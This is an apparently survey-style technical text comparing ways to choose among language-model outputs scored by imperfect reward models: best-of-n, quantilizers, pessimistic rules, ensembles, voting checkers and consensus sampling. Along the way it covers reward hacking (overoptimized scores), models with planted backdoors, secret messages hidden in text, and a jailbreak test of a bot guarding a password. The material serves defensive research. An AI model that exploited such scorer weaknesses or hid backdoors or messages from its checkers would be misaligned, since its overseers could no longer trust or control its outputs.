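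In the earlier example where the top-scoring 1% of outputs were worthless, the average true value under best-of-n peaked at 0.81 and fell to 0.36 at 100 candidates. Picking at random from the top tenth of candidates achieves about 0.85, whether there are 100 candidates or a million. About one pick in ten is worthless, but the rest are excellent outputs that score just below the top 1%. Soft best-of-n by rank reaches only about 0.81, even with unlimited candidates and the best λ.

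The main attraction of a quantilizer is its bound on expected cost. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes an output at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. Multiplying each output's probability by its cost and adding up gives, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

This bound and the factor of n for best-of-n both hold however wrong the score is, but the quantilizer's factor doesn't grow with the number of candidates. If the base policy averages $1 of damage per task, picking from the top tenth averages at most $10, whether the system draws 20 candidates or 20,000, while best-of-64 could average up to $64.

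A quantilizer can also reach the same average rank as best-of-n with a smaller factor. Picking from the top tenth gives an average rank of 0.95 with a factor of 10. Best-of-n needs 19 candidates to reach that rank, so its factor is 19.

The bound is useful only if the base policy is already fairly safe, and it covers only a single choice. A robot that picks from the top tenth 40 times can make a particular sequence of movements up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely as it is under the base policy. To keep the factor at 10, the robot would have to choose once among complete plans. The quantilizer also ignores differences within the top fraction, so it loses value when the score is accurate there.

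Sriraman and Block reach the same rule from a different starting point. They maximize the average score minus a penalty on any probability an output receives beyond M times its probability under the base policy, and prove that the solution is to draw from the top 1/M of the base policy's outputs. Their practical version draws n candidates and picks at random from the top n/M, rounded up. When n is at most M, this is best-of-n. When n is much larger than M, adding candidates mainly makes the estimate of the cutoff more precise.

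### Five candidates, one of them overrated

Suppose five candidates have scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The top candidate is actually worth 0, and each of the others is worth its score. The last column shows what each rule would achieve if the top candidate were worth 5.

| Rule | Chance of returning the top scorer | Average true value | Average true value if the top score were right |
|---|---|---|---|
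| Best-of-5 | 100% | 0 | 5.0 |
| Soft best-of-5, λ = 1 | 64% | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Soft best-of-5, λ = 0.5 | 43% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Quantilizer, top two | 50% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Quantilizer, top three | 33% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Random choice | 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Every rule that improves results when the score is wrong worsens them when the score is right. Picking from the top two outputs beats best-of-5 on average only if the top-scoring output is a failure with an inflated score in more than a fifth of tasks.

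The size of the error affects the two softer rules differently. If the failure scores 10 instead of 5, soft best-of-5 with λ = 1 returns it 99.6% of the time, while the quantilizer still returns it half the time. The quantilizer would also return the candidate only half the time if it deserved the higher score.

If the failure's harm is valued at −100, a random choice averages −18, picking from the top two averages −48, and best-of-5 always gets −100. When harm is rare but severe, the safest choice may be to ignore the score.

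### Pessimism

A pessimistic rule values an uncertain option towards the low end of what it might be worth. Huang and colleagues build this into the selection probabilities. Their rule multiplies the base policy's probability of an output with score s by

w = max(0, (s − t)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the threshold t makes w average 1. The system estimates t from a batch of n candidates. It then goes through up to n further candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to w, returning the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base policy.

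With β = 1, the five candidates above would have weights of 2.67, 1.67, 0.67, 0 and 0. Sampling in proportion to these weights returns the overrated failure 53% of the time. Above the threshold, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas in soft best-of-n it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and R, the rule can make no output more than about R/β times as likely, and about R/β candidates are enough to run it.

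The straight line comes from penalizing the average square of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. This matters because the average size of the scoring error on selected outputs is at most the square root of that average square times the score's root-mean-square error under the base policy. For best-of-64 the square root is 5.7, so a score with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 could be off by as much as 0.28 on average for the outputs it selects.

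Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, their pessimistic rule's shortfall against a good policy grows in proportion to the score's root-mean-square error ε, and that no rule can guarantee a better rate. Even with the best n, best-of-n can have a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for the pessimistic rule and 0.046 for best-of-n. The pessimistic rule needs somewhat more candidates, roughly 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3), and the right β depends on quantities an engineer usually doesn't know.

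For any fixed β, the guarantee holds for all sufficiently large n. If the true value starts above the guaranteed level, it may still fall as n grows, but it can't fall below that level.

The advantage was smaller in experiments. With answers from Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 candidates, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model. The only clear difference was with the OASST reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n lost 5.6% relative to a single answer and pessimism gained 0.9%, almost no change. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best β but didn't tune n for best-of-n. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the pessimistic rule, either giving better answers or needing fewer candidates.

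### Caution about unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to individual scores. In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" means rewarding a program for reaching situations it can't predict, while "caution" means penalizing it for them. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on answers the base policy wrote for GSM8K training problems. Its predictions tend to be poor for unfamiliar answers. The system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training the network doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as the score itself.

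The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 answers with OASST as the reward model:

| Problems | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most familiar answer. The penalty seems to have helped mainly by reducing the influence of that score, which was making the choices worse. Formatting may again explain part of this, since an answer without the required final line is also unfamiliar. The penalty moved the wrong answer in the earlier example, which lacked that line, from 1st place to 996th among 1,000.

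The larger networks predicted the activations more accurately but achieved 78% to 80% on GSM8K, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller ones. The researchers think this is because the larger networks could also predict unfamiliar answers, which made those answers harder to detect. Caution also assumes that the reward model's errors lie mostly in unfamiliar answers. It gives little penalty to mistakes the base policy makes all the time, and it may heavily penalize a correct but unusual solution.

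### Average value or win rate

Huang and colleagues judge selection rules by average true value. Sriraman and Block use the win rate, by which, as described earlier, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal. (Block is an author of both papers, and of *From Curiosity to Caution*.)

The two results are compatible because rare outputs affect the measures differently. The examples in which best-of-n does poorly give a small set of outputs very different true values, which can change the average greatly but hardly affects the win rate. Sriraman and Block also measure the scorer's error by misordered pairs instead of squared error. By their standard, the pessimistic rule can do worse than drawing from the top 1/M by an arbitrarily large factor, at least in constructed examples.

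For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the win rate and the average true value are equivalent. This may be why pessimism improved results so little in the mathematics experiments.

For the top-1/M rule, the bound on the shortfall in win rate multiplies the scorer's error by M instead of n, so it doesn't get worse as n grows. But an engineer has to tune M as carefully as n, so Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless someone needs a result that holds at large n.

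Win rate suits a chatbot whose answers people compare in pairs, but not an agent whose rare failures do great harm.

### Softer selection for robots

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-n in their robot simulations, with 75 candidate movements per decision. They tested four strengths of λ, relative to the typical spread of the scores. The table shows the settings they highlight, with 600 episodes for each:

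| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These strengths were 16, 8 and 2, so an engineer would have to know the type of error to choose well. The weakest setting, 0.5, lost most of the gain for the two arm errors. The gains are also uncertain. If the episodes were independent, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of almost 3 points, and picking the best of several settings tends to overstate its gain, which is another winner's curse.

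The 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% from best-of-75 with the perfect verifier. The difference may be due to chance, but even the perfect verifier's score covers only the next five steps, so it is also a proxy for finishing the task safely.

The researchers also reweighted safety and progress in the score, choosing the weights that gave the best accurate scores on saved decisions. Fitting the weights this way requires an accurate simulator, at least during the fitting. On the hardest human-safety tasks with an arm that was too strong, soft selection with the original weights completed 34 of 50 episodes safely, no better than the 35 for best-of-75. With the new weights, it completed 43 safely, and episodes with violations fell from 6 to 2.

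This success did not carry over to the other settings. Over all 57 cases not used for fitting, the new weights raised safe completion only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong. When it was too weak, safe completion fell and violations rose. With position errors, safe completion rose but so did violations, even though the researchers tested the weights on the same cases they had used to fit them.

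### What one score cannot reveal

Limits on n, soft selection, quantilizers, and Huang and colleagues' pessimism all change how often the system returns outputs at each score, but not the mix of good and bad outputs at that score. If a tenth of the outputs at every high score are dangerous, any of these rules that returns only high-scoring outputs will return a dangerous one a tenth of the time. For a single task, the average true value can't exceed the highest point of the calibration curve.

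Caution can separate two answers with the same score because it also uses the reward model's internal activations. But those activations come from the same model that produced the score, and Caution can still miss a mistake that looks familiar.

Without labels, the scores don't even show whether the calibration curve rises or falls at the top. Imagine two tasks with identical distributions of scores. In one, the top 1% of outputs are the best the base policy can produce, and in the other they are worthless. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat both tasks the same way. Favouring the top 1% returns worthless outputs on the second task, and avoiding them gives up the best outputs on the first. Telling the two tasks apart requires true values for some outputs, or another judge that makes different mistakes.

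## Several scorers, or agreement instead of a score

Best-of-n gives up redundancy, because one mistaken score can decide which output is returned. Engineers can restore some redundancy by using several scorers or by returning only outputs that several models agree on.

### Combining several scores

An *ensemble* is a group of scorers that rate the same candidates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. The simplest is to take their mean. A more cautious system takes the minimum, or subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, so that disagreement counts against a candidate. The table shows four invented candidates, with λ = 0.5:

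| Candidate | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9, 8, 4 | 7 | 4 | 4.7 | 8 |
| D | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the batch contains only A, B and C. The first scorer alone would select A, which it badly overrates. The mean selects C, the best candidate. The minimum and the variance penalty both select B, because one scorer underrates C. These two more cautious rules do better than the mean if the first scorer's mistake is larger. If it gave A a score of 14, the mean would select A, while the cautious rules would still select B.

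Candidate D is worthless, but all three scorers overrate it equally. Once D joins the batch, every rule chooses it.

The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. Adding 10 to all of one reward model's scores doesn't change which candidate has the highest mean, but that model will then rarely give the lowest score. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of a model's scores, which can even differ from task to task. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

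### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with public models. Their ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. Only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer differed. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

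When the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty, the gold score never fell with up to 12,500 candidates. When they were combined using the mean, it fell if the training data contained reversed labels. At the largest number of candidates, ensembles achieved a gold score about 30% higher than single reward models did when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when some were reversed. Coste and colleagues concluded that the minimum and the variance penalty practically eliminate overoptimization.

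Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They compared ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run with ensembles whose members each had their own. The table shows how often the chosen output beat a single draw, using the mean of five scorers with 3 billion parameters each:

| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
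| Five, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

A larger reward model judged the chosen outputs, but it was trained on the same comparisons as the scorers, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons also ranked the ensembles' choices above those of single scorers.

Reward models of nearly equal accuracy often chose different summaries. Two models with different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared a pretraining run.

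In these experiments the mean usually did as well as the cautious rules or better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found no rule that was clearly best. They had a small language model write 32 solutions to each arithmetic problem and used five reward models to choose among them. On 120 test problems, the mean chose a correct solution 10.0% of the time, and five other rules did so between 7.5% and 10.8% of the time. These differences were within the margin of error. A perfect scorer would have reached 37%. Using all five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

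Coste and colleagues saw an advantage for caution, perhaps because they used up to 12,500 candidates. The other two groups stopped at 64 and 32, and a rare, badly inflated score is less likely to appear among so few.

*From Curiosity to Caution* objects that ensembles take too much computation, since organizations typically train only one reward model for each kind of task. Coste and colleagues had argued in 2023 that fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model takes relatively little. But copies of one pretrained model form the less varied kind of ensemble, which helped less in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that save more computation by sharing more of the model, such as several small scoring layers on one shared model, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several.

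Disagreement can also count in a candidate's favor. *PRISM* (2026), a system that improves chip designs, adds a bonus for it. A design tool then measures the real results of the top-scoring candidates, so an overrated candidate wastes one test run and a surprisingly good one is worth finding. A robot that carries out the top-scoring movement has no such test first.

### Errors that all the scorers share

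By the formula given earlier for answers with correlated errors, the mean of n scorers is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent scorers, where r is the correlation between their errors. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and equal variances, one scorer chose an output worth 1.77 on average, and the best candidate was worth 2.51. Averaging five independent scorers would raise the 1.77 to 2.29. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers reach only 1.98, and adding more cannot raise the result above 2.05, the value for two independent scorers. In one set of tests, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

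They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose five scorers all give an output 8 points. The output may be worth 8, or it may be worth 0, with all five overrating it by 8. The scores are the same in both cases, so no way of combining them can distinguish the two. Disagreement between scorers reveals only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces. To detect shared errors, an engineer needs outside evidence of true value. Afrin and Shihab designed a statistical bound that uses such evidence, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

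Eisenstein and colleagues found that the scorers in an ensemble shared errors when used for reinforcement learning. After training, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with 8% of the replies in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent these habits because all its members rewarded them. Best-of-n could amplify such a preference quickly. If 8% of candidates contained lists and every scorer ranked those highest, best-of-8 would return a list 49% of the time.

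### One scorer to choose and another to estimate

A second scorer can also be used only to rate the winner after the first scorer has chosen it. If the second scorer's errors average zero for every candidate and are independent of the first scorer's, the selection doesn't bias them, so the second score equals the winner's true value on average.

In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's first score averages 3.55. Scoring it again gives an average of 1.77, which matches its true value. But the system still returns the same output, which is worth 0.73 less than the best candidate.

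If both scorers took part in the choice instead, the system would return a better output, worth 2.05 on average. The mean of its two scores would be 3.07, though, and no unused scorer would remain to correct that estimate. (Shrinkage could correct it if the variances were known.)

The fresh score is also biased if the scorers share errors. With an error correlation of 0.5, it overrates the winner by 0.89, half as much as the first score does. This effect appears in Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries. When the number of candidates increased from one to 64, the chosen summary's average score rose by 2.21 points according to the reward model that chose it, by 1.96 according to reward models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 according to those from other runs. Even 1.68 may be too high, because all the reward models were trained on the same comparisons.

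In 2010, Hado van Hasselt introduced a way to estimate the value of the best available action in reinforcement learning, using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) describes this *double estimator* as biased downwards. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) shows why this doesn't contradict the argument above. The fresh estimate is correct on average for the chosen action, but that action is sometimes not the best one, so on average the estimate is too low for the best action.

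According to *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), the two halves of the data can also swap roles, and averaging the two results makes the estimate less noisy. With best-of-n, however, the two scorers may choose different candidates, and the average is then not an estimate of either candidate's quality.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use a similar method to evaluate systems that search for better instructions. They repeatedly split the test questions in two, weight the instructions by their results on one part, and measure performance on the other. This estimates how well the whole procedure works, not how good one winner is. In their main experiments, an instruction with 80% accuracy gets only 1.2 times the weight of one with 60%, so the estimate can differ from the performance of a system that always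 uses the top scorer.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions from the self-rewriting systems described earlier on 64 fresh questions reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth of a run's evaluation budget. Using separate questions inside the loop did not help. The system chose a new instruction using just eight of its 16 questions and kept it only if it also won on the other eight. Final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the simple rule, a difference within the noise.

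### Checkers that vote on each output

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, apply voting to the acceptance test. A model writes one output, and several checkers, all copies of one language model, vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the system discards the output and draws a new one. Let b be the share of bad outputs, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad or a good output gets enough votes. The share of returned outputs that are bad is then

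b P_bad / (b P_bad + (1 − b) P_good).

As with any rule that returns the first output to pass a test, more redraws don't raise this share.

In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. One checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the returned answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the other test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. Six checkers reduced leaks from 22% to 3.2%.

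Watts and Sokol say that an output needed four approvals out of six, but their results fit a threshold of three. For the mathematics problem, their published prediction is 15.5% wrong answers, and the formula gives 15.4% with three approvals and 3.7% with four. The checkers accepted 42% of answers, which also fits a threshold of three. A threshold of four might therefore have done better than these results suggest.

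They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as compute increases, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. If it is unsafe, stricter voting raises the failure rate. Suppose each checker approves good outputs 73% of the time, but 1% of outputs have a subtle fault and each checker approves those 90% of the time. If an output needs at least three approvals out of six, about 1% of the returned outputs have the fault. If it needs at least 80 out of 100, about 13% do, because most good outputs no longer pass. The faulty outputs are overrated failures, and a strict vote selects for them much as best-of-n does.

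Watts and Sokol estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked output in the mathematics test, based on 100 sample outputs, and 160 times as much in the password test, based on 50. A fault that appears in one output in a thousand and that checkers tend to approve would probably be missing from both samples, so the figures are not credible as safety estimates.

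### Agreement between models

Instead of scoring outputs, a system can look for agreement between the models that write them, which is the idea behind majority voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counts two programs as agreeing if they produce the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, even if their text differs. When all the models on a panel agreed, their programs passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. Some of this difference is probably because models tend to agree on easy problems.

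On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than the same number of answers sampled from one model of similar accuracy.

Essays rarely match, and they have no behavior to compare. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares how likely different models are to write the same text. Its method, *consensus sampling*, uses k models. The engineer assumes at least s are safe but doesn't need to know which.

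1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability of that exact output under each of the k models.
3. Return the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain, which means returning nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, the two smallest average 0.085 and all three average 0.09, so the system accepts the output with probability 0.085/0.09, or about 94%. Suppose instead that one model has a hidden defect and writes a certain harmful program half the time, while the other two would each write it once in a million draws. When that program is drawn, the system accepts it only about six times in a million.

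### The guarantee and its price

In any one round, the chance of drawing a particular output is the average of its k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't be more than the output's average probability under the s safest models. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and over R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models,

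where risk is the probability of returning an unsafe output. The bound holds for any set of outputs that someone might call unsafe, even if nobody can recognize them. Best-of-n has a similar bound with a factor of n, but it uses the risk of the model that writes the candidates, so it gives no protection if that model is the dangerous one.

A larger R weakens the bound but makes abstaining less common. How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same thing. For three models of which two are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, Kalai and colleagues show that the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time. If each safe model has a risk of one in a million, the trade-off is:

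| Rounds (R) | Risk at most, per million tasks | Abstains at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% |

An overlap of 0.2 may be far too optimistic for long texts, because small differences in style can add up. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained by identical methods had very little overlap. If the chance of accepting an output in each round were one in a million, the system would need about 700,000 rounds to have an even chance of returning an output. The bound would grow in proportion to the number of rounds and would then rule out little.

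One way to increase overlap is to have a small, trusted model write the final text using short hints from larger models. Another is to run one model with several sets of instructions. But more similar models are also more likely to share a dangerous fault, and if all of them are unsafe on some task, consensus sampling gives no protection. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models.

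The method also needs the exact probability of each output, which is hard to get for models that write out their reasoning first, because the probability of the answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. The bound covers only a single task, so the risk can build up over many tasks.

### Why not take the output that looks best

Unlike best-of-n, consensus sampling deliberately doesn't pick the output that looks best. Kalai and colleagues argue that some dangers, such as security holes planted in code or secret messages hidden in ordinary text, can't be found by inspecting an output, however capable the inspector. If one model writes something that looks better than anything the others would write, that model may be more capable than the others, but it could also be malicious. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the US standards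 agency approved. By their account, it looked like the best-designed option at the time but was found years later to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

This rule throws away rare excellent answers. Suppose one of three models finds a brilliant solution in 1% of its draws, and the other two would each write it once in a million draws. With s = 2 and 20 rounds, consensus sampling returns that solution at most once in 50,000 tasks, whereas best-of-64 with the first model and an accurate scorer would return it 47% of the time. Consensus sampling would return a backdoor with the same probabilities just as rarely as the brilliant solution.

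Kalai and colleagues accept this cost as unavoidable. They prove that when any s of the models might be the safe ones, no other rule can both abstain less often and have a better worst-case bound. But their result covers only rules that judge an output by its probabilities under the models. A reliable outside check can sometimes distinguish an excellent answer from a sabotaged one. If the only question is whether a mathematical proof is correct, a proof checker can settle it, even if only one model could have written the proof. No such general check exists for a program that might contain a hidden security hole, so the case for giving up the rare excellent answer is much stronger there.
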